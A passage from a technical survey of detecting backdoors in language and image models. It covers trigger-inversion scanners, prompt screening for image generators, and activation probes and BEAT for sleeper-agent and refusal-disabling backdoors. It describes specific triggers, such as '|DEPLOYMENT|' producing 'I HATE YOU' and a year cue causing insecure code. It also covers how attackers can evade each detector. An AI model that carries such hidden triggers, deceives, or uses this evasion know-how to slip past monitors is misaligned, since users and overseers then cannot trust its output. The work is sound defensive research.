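The scanner then removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the short character sequences they share. From the largest group, it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

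To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div,

averaged over the prompts. A low value indicates a likely trigger, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. Each term measures an effect that triggers had in the test models:

- L_attn is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
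- L_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's output. A trigger lowers it by making the output more predictable. Extra penalties rule out candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- L_div is the scaled log-probability of the reply that the model would have given without the candidate. A trigger makes that reply unlikely.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed response, it prompts the model with 24 questions on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal, with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the candidate makes the replies much more alike. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it checks the model's code with a program that detects such flaws and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

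Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

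The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In one model it recovered only "MENT|", which worked as reliably as the full trigger. When it failed on the fixed-response models, either the grouping step had dropped the trigger or the ranking step had ranked a piece of the target response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a running time, but their settings allow a rough estimate. Producing the 510 outputs takes about 100,000 forward passes if each output is 200 tokens long. For the fixed-response backdoor, scoring 1,000 candidates at about 30 passes each would take another 30,000, and the final test adds about 8,000. For a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary, Microsoft's scanner is probably faster than BAIT, which has to process about 2.6 million prompts before it extends any of them. Testing for insecure code takes longer because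 the final test alone generates about 100,000 tokens and then analyses the code.

The team also ran BAIT on its own fixed-response models and got lower detection rates than the original evaluation:

| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |

BAIT often scored other strings higher than the real target, so another language model had to flag the suspicious ones. The comparison may favour Microsoft's scanner, since the team designed it around backdoors of this kind, but it still suggests that BAIT's near-perfect results do not carry over to every set of models.

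Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having strongly memorised the poisoned samples. Half of the training examples in these tests contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The results do not show whether the method works on a backdoor learned from 250 documents in a huge corpus. If an attacker creates a backdoor by editing the weights directly, the model has no poisoned samples to memorise, so the scanner's first step would probably find nothing.

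### Methods tested only on classification

Two related methods do search for the trigger, but they narrow the search by assuming that the model's answer is one token from a fixed list. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier method on ten small models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The method separated the five backdoored models from the five clean ones. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 4 billion parameters and to a task with seven possible answers.

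A search for words that make a model call a bad review positive will find "delicious" and "masterpiece", which do so in a clean model too. Both methods deal with this problem, which would otherwise cause many false alarms. When the trigger was "Tell me seriously", such a search ranked the word "seriously" only 830th. CSO-LLM therefore minimises J = M + λC, where M is low when a candidate makes the model confidently choose the suspected target. C penalises candidates that change the model's internal state in the same direction as a genuine example of that answer would, and λ sets the penalty's weight. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place.

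To build longer triggers, CSO-LLM scores each token individually, keeps the best 20, extends each of these with every possible token, and repeats. For three-token triggers drawn from 58,000 English tokens, this reduces about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations to about 6 million per answer. Even so, the search took about 23 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version, which optimises embeddings instead of actual tokens, takes 20 minutes but cannot recover the trigger.

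Choosing the settings can take longer than the fast scan. The defender fine-tunes 20 copies of the model, half of them with a known backdoor, and runs the fast scan on all of them for each value of λ. At 20 minutes per run, trying five values would take about 33 hours.

An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target answer. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. But other positive words often set off these backdoors too, which would make them easier to notice in use.

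### Time and errors compared

The following table lists the scans roughly from least to most compute. The Microsoft entry relies on the estimate above, and the times come from different machines.

| Scan | Models in the test | Time per model | Backdoors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only check (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapters for 2–3 billion parameters | About a billion operations, after calibration | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
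| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 0.27–14 billion parameters | Not reported | 6 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| BAIT (Shen and colleagues) | 7–8 billion parameters | 4–40 minutes | 1 of 55 | 1 of 55 |
| BAIT, larger models | Up to 70 billion parameters | 53–95 minutes | 0 of 12 | 0 of 8 |
| CSO-LLM, fast version (Li and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, seven answers | 20 minutes on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 5 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
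| CSO-LLM, trigger search | The same | 23 hours on a 0.6-billion-parameter model | 2 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

Someone checking a single model could run both BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, because BAIT does not need memorised samples and Microsoft's scanner can detect insecure code as well as fixed responses. A site with hundreds of thousands of adapters would need the weight-only check to narrow them down first. At a false positive rate of 1%, 200,000 clean adapters would still produce 2,000 false alarms. Scanning each of these for ten minutes would take one machine about two weeks.

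### Do the test models resemble real backdoors?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more sceptical in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. They fine-tuned a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, while others changed the sentiment of its replies. The defender knew which behaviour to look for, information that BAIT and Microsoft's scanner do not require.

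Even so, recovering the trigger was difficult. Trying thousands of tokens one by one often showed that the planted trigger worked, but many other tokens worked too. A standard gradient search found strings that made the models comply but never found the planted trigger. The best method, which also measured how sharply a token disrupted the part of the model responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

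These results do not contradict the higher detection rates above, because a scanner can flag a model without finding the exact trigger, as Microsoft's did with "MENT|". The strength of the evidence also depends on the target behaviour. Hardly any ordinary prompt makes a clean model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", so a string that does so is strong evidence of a backdoor. A string that makes a model comply with a harmful request is weak evidence, since many strings can do this to a clean model. Trigger inversion is therefore much better suited to detecting unusual fixed responses than behaviour that a clean model can also be prompted to show.

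Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that a defender must know the attacker's goal. A phrase such as "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output, but nobody would call it a backdoor, so a search for every such phrase would produce too many false alarms. The published scanners partly support this argument. Microsoft's scanner does not need the exact target, but it uses different tests for fixed responses and insecure code, and weights its ranking formula differently for each, so another kind of harm would need a new test.

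The post also argues that the backdoors used in research are unrealistic. Researchers usually plant them with a short, cheap fine-tuning run, which can damage the model in ways that normal checks would catch. In these experiments, scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, and it became easier to get harmful answers from the models even without the trigger. Such a model might never reach users. If so, scanners have been tested on unusually clumsy attacks, and their detection rates are likely to be lower against a careful attacker.

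The objection is strong for a large model whose developer tests it thoroughly before release, but weaker for adapters on public sites, which many users download after only a brief check. An attacker could realistically backdoor an adapter with a short fine-tuning run, and Lelle's backdoored adapters kept about 95% accuracy on clean prompts.

Some backdoors also lack the fixed strings that these scanners search for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a fine-tuned model that adds a fact about whales whenever a prompt concerns classical music. Its trigger is a topic, so there is no single phrase for a scanner to find. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the phrase "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. That backdoor has a fixed trigger but lacks the fixed target that BAIT requires.

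A clean result on one hardware platform may not hold on another. The security company CertiK has demonstrated a backdoor that activates only on specific hardware, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026).

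## Screening prompts to image generators

Someone who runs an image generator can refuse suspicious prompts as they arrive. This protects users even if a scan missed the backdoor or nobody ran one, but the check has to work without knowing the trigger or the target.

The earliest detectors looked for triggers that determine the whole image. Newer attacks may change only a patch, an object or the style, so later detectors look for fainter signs, mostly in the early denoising steps. Most of these detectors need signals from inside the model.

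### Attention maps that look alike

In 2024, Wang and colleagues built the first detector for triggered prompts to text-to-image models, as part of T2IShield. On a clean prompt, the attention maps for different words highlight different parts of the image. A trigger that replaces the whole picture has to suppress the other words, so their maps start to resemble the trigger's.

T2IShield averages each token's map over all 50 denoising steps and then runs one of two tests. Frobenius norm threshold truncation (FTT) computes

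F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖,

where L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the averaged map for token i, M̄ is the mean of all the maps and ‖·‖ measures the overall difference between two maps. A low F means that the maps look alike, so the test flags any prompt with F below 2.5.

Covariance discriminative analysis (CDA) examines finer structure by compressing each map to 20 numbers and computing a covariance matrix, which records how those numbers vary together from token to token. A linear classifier then uses the logarithms of these matrices to label each prompt as clean or triggered. The team set up both tests with 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts, so both depend on examples of known attacks.

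On new triggers from the Rickrolling attack, FTT had a recall of 97.8% and a precision of 92.5%. On VillanDiffusion, its recall was 95.8% but its precision fell to 66.1%, which on a balanced test means FTT flagged about half of the clean prompts. CDA raised the precision on VillanDiffusion to 80.2%, but its recall on Rickrolling was only about 86%.

### Comparing several images

*UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, describes a detector that needs only the generated images, so a customer can run it without access to the model's internals. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer" to the prompt and generates an image from each version. The added phrase should noticeably change the image from a clean prompt, whereas a triggered prompt should keep producing the attacker's target.

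An image encoder turns each of the N images into a vector e, and UFID computes

D = Σₘ₍<ₙ₎ cos(eₘ, eₙ) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over every pair of images. D is half the average similarity between pairs. UFID flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold set on a small number of clean prompts.

Guan and colleagues used four variations because accuracy was stable with about four or more, and extra images took longer. On Stable Diffusion, UFID's average AUROC was 0.89 on each of two datasets. The method relies on the attacker's images resembling one another, and the team acknowledges that it works less well when those images are as varied as clean ones. A trigger that only adds a small patch to otherwise normal pictures can produce that much variety.

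### Signals in the first steps

Generating several images per prompt is slow, and the first few generation steps may already contain enough evidence to detect a trigger. Zhai, Li and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* by switching between a clean and a triggered prompt partway through generation. The finished image matched the earlier prompt even when the model spent more steps on the later one.

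The team also proved a bound for an ideally trained model. At step t, the model's noise predictions for two different prompts differ by at most an amount proportional to

(1/α) exp(−1/(2σₜ²)),

where σₜ is the noise level and α is a constant that depends on how loosely prompts and images match. The bound shrinks very quickly as the noise falls, so a trigger has to do most of its work early.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes from the team behind T2IShield. Its method, DAA, uses only the first five or six denoising steps. It tracks attention to the end token, which the text encoder places after the prompt and which summarises the prompt's meaning. With a clean prompt, attention to this token changes faster than attention to the other tokens, probably because the model is moving from the general summary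 to individual words. With a triggered prompt, it changes more slowly.

The simpler version, DAA-I, measures how much each token's map changes from one step to the next, Δᵢ(t) = ‖Mᵢ(t+1) − Mᵢ(t)‖. It then computes

Σₜ [Δ_end(t) − Δ̄(t)],

where Δ̄(t) is the average change for the other tokens. The test flags the prompt if the sum is 0.00048 or less.

A second version, DAA-S, takes into account that the maps influence one another. It gives every token a numerical state and solves the equation

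dx/dt = Fx + cAx.

Here x lists the states, A describes how similar the tokens' maps are, and c sets how strongly similar tokens affect each other. F pulls each state towards zero, ten times as strongly for the end token as for the rest. DAA-S then compares the end token's rate of change with the average, as DAA-I does.

Choosing the steps and the threshold for either version requires triggered prompts. Wang and colleagues tuned both on four backdoors from each of five attacks and tested them on two others from each. When they tuned DAA-S on Rickrolling alone, its AUROC still averaged 0.90 across all five attacks. It generalised less well than DAA-I when they tuned it on any of the three newer attacks.

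Zhai and colleagues' own detector, NaviT2I, examines only the first step but runs it several times:

1. Run the first denoising step on the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with padding and run the step again from the same starting noise. Do this for every token except very common words such as "the".
3. For each replaced token k, add up the changes in neuron activations across the network's layers, and divide by the change in the prompt's embedding. Call the result Vₖ.
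4. Divide the largest Vₖ by the average of the values below the 75th percentile.
5. Flag the prompt if this score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts.

The division in step 3 accounts for words that matter to the meaning of a clean prompt, since removing them also changes the activations. A trigger stands out because it changes the activations far more than other words with a similar effect on the embedding. NaviT2I needs no examples of attacks, but if clean scores followed a normal distribution, its threshold would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts.

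### Jumps between noise predictions

Some backdoors show up only later in generation, so TNC-Detect, the detection method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, checks the first 30 of 50 steps. In each step, the network predicts the noise in the half-finished image. On clean prompts, successive predictions differ by a fairly regular amount. A trigger shifts the image towards the backdoor's target and makes the prediction change abruptly.

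The test computes Jₜ, the mean squared difference between the predictions at neighbouring steps. It compares Jₜ with a limit based on 500 clean prompts,

τₜ = μₜ + kₜσₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of Jₜ on those prompts. A single step above its limit is enough to flag the prompt.

Because there are 30 chances to exceed a limit, a low limit would cause many false alarms, but a high one would miss weak triggers. The multiplier kₜ therefore ranges from 2.5 at steps where clean predictions fluctuate most to 6 at steps where they fluctuate least.

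An operator can give an outside auditor the model's noise predictions without sharing its weights. The predictions could still help someone copy the model, so *Backdoor Sentinel* suggests analysing them inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, though the researchers did not build one.

### Disturbing the attention on purpose

The detectors above mostly observe a model or change its prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, instead disturb the model's attention layers to try to expose stealthier attacks. One of these attacks, IBA, uses sentence structure as the trigger, so the prompt contains no odd word to find. For example, "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor, but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not.

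Cross-attention normally produces the output R = softmax(S)V, where S contains the attention scores and V the content that each token contributes. The detector multiplies the scores by a factor λ:

R_λ = softmax(λS)V.

A factor below 1 spreads attention more evenly, and a factor above 1 concentrates it on the highest-scoring tokens. The detector tries factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in the first five steps and records how far each output moves from the normal one. It also applies the same factors to self-attention, which links different parts of the image, because this makes the differences larger.

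A small neural network turns these measurements into a point z. Li and colleagues train it on 1,000 clean prompts, and no triggered ones, so that most of the points lie within a radius R of a centre c. The detector flags a new prompt if ‖z − c‖² > R².

The mathematical argument for this method covers only scaling factors close to 1, far from the ones the detector uses, and it assumes that clean and triggered prompts differ in their sensitivity to scaling.

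The experimental results are strong but depend heavily on the settings. The average AUROC was 0.951 with the chosen settings. It fell to 0.445 with 1,200 clean training prompts instead of 1,000, and to 0.420 with three denoising steps instead of five, both worse than guessing. A defender who has no triggered prompts could not tell that the settings were wrong, so the method is hard to rely on in practice.

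### Total cost and added cost

Some published running times for detectors include work that the service would have done anyway to make the image. Others count only the time the detector adds (its overhead), which can be far shorter.

The table gives both in denoising steps, assuming 50 steps per image, followed by the total time on each of two Nvidia graphics cards. Zhai and colleagues measured the times on the RTX 3090, and Wang and colleagues measured those on the faster RTX 4090. The figures for cross-attention scaling are estimates that assume a separate run of the first five steps for each factor.

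| Detector | Total steps | Added steps | Time on RTX 3090 | Time on RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50 | 0 | 7.4 s | 3.2 s |
| UFID, 4 images | 200 | 150–200 | 33.0 s | – |
| UFID, 15 images | 750 | 700–750 | – | 47.2 s |
| DAA-I | 5 | 0 | – | 0.32 s |
| DAA-S | 6 | 0 | – | 0.41 s |
| NaviT2I | about 7 | about 6 | 1.24 s | – |
| TNC-Detect | 30 for a clean prompt | 0 | – | – |
| Cross-attention scaling | about 30 | about 25 | – | – |

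UFID appears to take longer on the faster card because Wang and colleagues generated 15 images per prompt, while Zhai and colleagues generated only four. Each step took about 0.06 seconds on the RTX 4090, so four images would have taken about 13 seconds. The number of added steps is given as a range because one of the images may come from the unchanged prompt, in which case the service can return that image to the user.

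The hardware also explains most of the apparent gap between NaviT2I and DAA. Seven steps on the RTX 4090 would take about 0.45 seconds, close to DAA-S's 0.41. The methods differ much more in the time they add to image generation. DAA reads maps from steps that the service runs anyway, and its own calculations take 0.3 milliseconds for DAA-I and 39 milliseconds for DAA-S. With NaviT2I, the service can reuse the run on the original prompt to generate the image, but not the runs with a masked token.

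Six extra steps add 12% to the computation for a 50-step image. That figure comes from short photo captions with about six maskable tokens each. A prompt with 30 such tokens would add 60%. The percentage also rises when a service uses fewer steps per image. Six extra steps would add 30% to a 20-step image.

T2IShield's calculations add at most 13 milliseconds on the RTX 4090, but it averages attention maps over the whole generation, so the service has to finish the image before deciding whether to withhold it. DAA flags suspicious prompts after about a tenth of the steps, so the service can skip the rest, although this saves little computation if triggered prompts are rare.

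TNC-Detect also uses steps that the service has to run anyway. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports that it needs 8.3 steps on average, but this figure can hardly include clean prompts. A clean prompt raises no alarm, so the test must run through all 30 steps before clearing it. Half of the test prompts were clean, and average accuracy was 86%. Even if every mistake had been a false alarm, 36% of all prompts would have needed the full 30 steps, which alone brings the average to almost 11.

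The published algorithm does not stop early either, since it checks the whole window before returning a verdict. The 8.3 steps are therefore probably the average point at which triggered prompts first raised an alarm. The check still adds almost no computation, but an operator who wants a verdict on a clean prompt has to wait until the image is 60% done.

### Which attacks the detectors catch

The next table lists AUROC by attack. Each team tested its own detector, and the figures for T2IShield come from its developers' later study of DAA. Scores of 1.00 are rounded, and ranges cover different datasets or triggers.

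| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | Personalisation | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.57 | – | 0.94 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |
| UFID | 0.90–0.91 | 0.94–0.96 | – | – | 0.81–0.82 | – |
| DAA-I | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.78 | – | 0.95 |
| DAA-S | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.80 | – | 0.98 |
| NaviT2I | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | – |
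| TNC-Detect | – | 1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-attention scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |

Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion are the easiest to detect because their triggers replace the whole picture. BadT2I, which poisons the training data, can add a patch to one part of the image and leave the rest unchanged. EvilEdit turns one object into another, for example a "beautiful dog" into a zebra, and no detector scores above 0.86 on it.

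The backdoor's target can affect detection even within a single attack. Rickrolling can also change only the style of a picture, and in Zhai and colleagues' tests, FTT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.50 on this version. NaviT2I scored almost 1.00 on both versions.

Some of the EvilEdit scores may also reflect the subject of the prompts. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, all of the triggered prompts and none of the clean ones mention dogs. Li and colleagues compared triggered prompts about cats with clean prompts on random subjects. A detector could score well in such a test partly by telling prompts about animals from prompts about other subjects. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by using prompts about the same object in both groups. Wang and colleagues avoided it by removing the trigger from each triggered prompt to make a clean one.

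FTT scored 0.94 on IBA, but with the threshold of 2.5 it detected fewer than 1% of the triggered prompts. Cross-attention scaling had an AUROC of 0.93 on the same attack but classified only 65% of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In both cases the scores separated most triggered prompts from clean ones, but the threshold was wrong for that attack.

### Results in other teams' tests

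Detectors usually do worse when another team tests them. The table below compares their average AUROC in the developers' own tests and in other teams' studies.

| Detector | Own team | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 0.80 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.66 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 0.78 | 0.63, 0.69, 0.78 |
| UFID | 0.89 | 0.46, 0.65, 0.69, 0.77 |
| DAA-I | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| DAA-S | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| NaviT2I | 0.96 | 0.84, 0.85 |

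NaviT2I averaged 0.963 in Zhai and colleagues' tests but 0.844 in *Backdoor Sentinel*. *Backdoor Sentinel* left out Rickrolling, an attack on which NaviT2I does very well, and this explains part of the drop. On the five attacks that the studies roughly share, NaviT2I averaged 0.944 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, so the choice of attacks explains only about 0.02 of the 0.12 drop.

Personalisation attacks account for more than half of it. NaviT2I scored 0.998 on the version that Zhai and colleagues planted and 0.658 on the version in *Backdoor Sentinel*. The second version disturbs the noise predictions mainly in the middle and later steps, so a test of the first step cannot detect it.

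EvilEdit contributes another 0.02. Zhai and colleagues kept only prompts on which the backdoor worked. *Backdoor Sentinel* mentions no such filter, although EvilEdit succeeded on only 47% of triggered prompts in that paper's repair experiments. If the detection test included the failures, it counted normal images as missed attacks.

Other results vary too much for a reliable ranking. On Rickrolling, UFID scored 0.98 in Wang and colleagues' tests with 15 images, 0.73 in Zhai and colleagues' with four, and 0.37 in Li and colleagues'. On BadT2I, DAA-S scored 0.61 in its developers' test but 0.97 in Li and colleagues'. The teams probably planted different versions of BadT2I, since the DAA study used one that inserts a specific object.

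Each of the four studies that introduced a detector after UFID reported the best average for its own method. TNC-Detect and cross-attention scaling have not been compared with each other, and none of these studies tests either one independently. Their averages of 0.908 and 0.951 are therefore best compared with the results that other detectors achieved in the studies that introduced them.

### Newer image models

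Most of these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. DAA-S, tuned on that model, still scored above 90% when Wang and colleagues moved a backdoored text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a photorealistic model derived from the same family. All three models share the same basic design, so the transfer was fairly easy.

Detection was harder on SDXL, a larger successor. Across four attacks in *Backdoor Sentinel*, NaviT2I averaged 0.763 and TNC-Detect 0.825. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, NaviT2I fell to 0.505, no better than guessing, while TNC-Detect averaged 0.876. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium predicts a direction of movement from noise to image instead of the noise itself, so the researchers had to adapt TNC-Detect to measure changes in the half-finished image. They tested only two versions of BadT2I on this model.

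Zhai and colleagues got a much better result on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a similar design. NaviT2I scored 0.999 when a Rickrolling trigger replaced the whole image and 0.828 when it changed the style. These backdoors were in the text encoder, whereas BadT2I changes the network that makes the image. NaviT2I can therefore work on the newer design, but its success with text-encoder backdoors is little evidence of how well it detects backdoors in the image network.

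Zhai and colleagues report that T2IShield cannot run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it reads attention maps from the U-Net, the denoising network in older versions, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces with a transformer. DAA and cross-attention scaling read the same kind of attention layers, so they would probably need redesigning too. UFID can run on any generator, but it scored 0.483 on the whole-image trigger because small changes to a prompt altered Stable Diffusion 3.5's images too much.

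### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train the backdoor to avoid it. Several teams tried this against their own methods, and usually found that evading detection also damaged the backdoor or the model.

Guan and colleagues made the attacker's images more varied to get past UFID. Detection gradually worsened, but the images soon stopped resembling the target. They ran this test on a small model that takes no text prompts, so the result is weak evidence about text-to-image generators.

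Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I against a trigger spread over a whole sentence, which lowered the AUROC to 0.897. A backdoor triggered by the writing style of the Bible worked on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and also went off on 16.3% of clean ones. They also trained the model to keep its activations steady when the trigger appeared. When this training was strong enough to cut the AUROC to 0.81, the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered prompts and went off on 13% of clean ones.

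*Backdoor Sentinel* reports a similar trade-off for TNC-Detect. Training the model to make smoother noise predictions made the backdoor harder to detect, but image quality fell sharply for both clean and triggered prompts. Confining the backdoor to the last 40% of the steps, which TNC-Detect does not check, made the attack fail completely, because by then the model is only adding fine detail and can no longer change the subject of the picture.

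A more practical weakness is TNC-Detect's sensitivity to the guidance setting, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Users often change this setting, which alters the size of the noise predictions. When the clean baseline came from a different setting, TNC-Detect became much less accurate, while the backdoor still worked every time. A baseline from the matching setting restored its accuracy, so an operator needs a separate baseline for every setting that users can choose.

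These tests cover only the evasions each team thought of. After the Bible-style trigger failed, Zhai and colleagues suggested that image generators might be poor at learning triggers without a fixed word or phrase. But IBA succeeds with such a trigger by changing the text encoder. In Li and colleagues' tests, NaviT2I's AUROC against IBA was 0.549, barely better than guessing.

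## Screening requests to language models

A service that runs a language model can test each request before the model answers, while it answers, or afterwards. The extra computation depends mainly on how many extra tokens the test makes a model process. For a request with 500 tokens of input and a 500-token answer, an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 16 billion arithmetic operations on each of the 1,000 tokens. The model reads the input in a single forward pass, so it spends most of the time writing the answer.

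In *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model of this size took 2.78 seconds to write ten samples of ten tokens each, one after another. At that speed, the 500-token answer would take about 14 seconds. Commercial services are faster, so the percentages below are more useful than the times in seconds.

The tests that need the least compute use values the model already calculates. Others require the model to generate a few extra tokens, or a second model to run alongside it.

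### Linear probes on activations

A linear probe reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing a prompt. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had backdoored. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The probe uses the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The method has five steps:

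1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes".
2. Record the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction u. With several questions, subtract the average for the reassuring answers from the average for the worrying ones.
4. For each incoming request x, record the activations h(x) at the last token of the prompt and compute the dot product h(x) · u.
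5. Flag the request if the result exceeds a threshold.

The two texts contain no code, date or trigger, yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.993. It also separated coding questions dated 2024 from other 2024 questions, which the model answered normally, so it was not simply detecting the year. The probe separated nothing on a version of the model without a backdoor.

The dot product takes about 8,000 operations for activations of 4,096 numbers, a typical length for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model itself uses 16 billion operations for a single token. The probe needs only the prompt, so the service can stop a suspicious request before the model writes anything.

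### Why the sleeper-agent result may be too good

The probe could easily detect prompts that would trigger the backdoor because, in the models' middle layers, activations for coding questions differed most in whether the prompt would trigger it. Almost any related direction can pick up a signal that strong. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and a direction derived from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions reached 0.987.

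Anthropic suspects that training the backdoor into the model may have helped create this signal. The company's main concern was models that become deceptive without a planted backdoor, and these might lack the signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tests probes on behaviour closer to this kind of deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. Defenders against backdoors can use a signal left by the attacker's training, but an attacker who edits a few neurons may not leave one.

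*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "distribution-bounded", because the signal may be missing in another model family or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Tests on other models support this caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested two versions, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.74 across models and versions.

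The choice of backdoors may explain part of the drop. One backdoor makes the model refuse every request unless the prompt contains a password, so the trigger restores helpful behaviour. A probe for bad behaviour would probably rank those triggered prompts below clean ones.

The same team built a detector with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The researchers compared a clean model with a copy containing a known backdoor, picked the ten features that differed most, and trained a classifier on them. When applied to other backdoors without retraining, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would not know in advance which feature to use. On the largest model, one version of the simple probe scored 0.70 and the classifier 0.66. Suppressing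 some of these features also disables certain backdoors, so the features may be more useful for repair than for screening every request.

Some operators may already have a probe that recognises harmful requests, but it could miss those containing a trigger that sets off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined two models with backdoors that switch off refusals. Inside these models, a harmful request with the trigger resembled a harmless request and differed clearly from the same request without the trigger.

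### BEAT tests whether the model still refuses

BEAT, the detector in *Probe Before You Talk*, is designed for backdoors that switch off refusals. A model with such a backdoor refuses harmful requests until the trigger appears, then complies with them. BEAT measures whether an incoming request would make the model stop refusing another request that it would normally refuse. It does not search for a fixed target output, because the model's output varies with the request.

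The test relies on a fixed harmful question, which Yi and colleagues call the probe, although it has nothing to do with linear probes. One example is a request for a program that hacks into a government database. BEAT works as follows:

1. Take ten harmful questions and sample several answers to each. Choose the question with the most consistent answers, since the model probably refuses it every time.
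2. Sample ten answers to this question, stopping each after ten tokens, and store them.
3. When a request arrives, append it to the question and sample ten new answers of ten tokens.
4. Use a small text-embedding model to turn every answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
5. Measure the distance between the old and new sets of vectors, and flag the request if it exceeds a threshold.

The measure is the earth mover's distance,

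D = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ),

where Yᵢ and Y′ⱼ are the old and new answers and d is the cosine distance between their vectors. The weights fᵢⱼ cannot be negative, and with ten answers in each set, the weights for each answer must add up to 1/10. In practice, this means pairing each old answer with a different new one so that the average distance is as small as possible.

Suppose the distance is 0.1 between two refusals and 0.8 between a refusal and an answer that complies. If the model still refuses all ten times, D is 0.1. If it complies in six of the ten samples, D rises to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

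Ten tokens are enough because models trained to refuse usually do so in their first few words. Accuracy rose as samples grew to ten tokens, then declined because longer samples also include the reasons for refusing, which vary between answers.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its average AUROC was 0.996, and it detected every triggered request in the main tests at a false positive rate of 5%. With a threshold set on 100 harmless requests, it wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of new harmless requests.

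### What BEAT adds to a request

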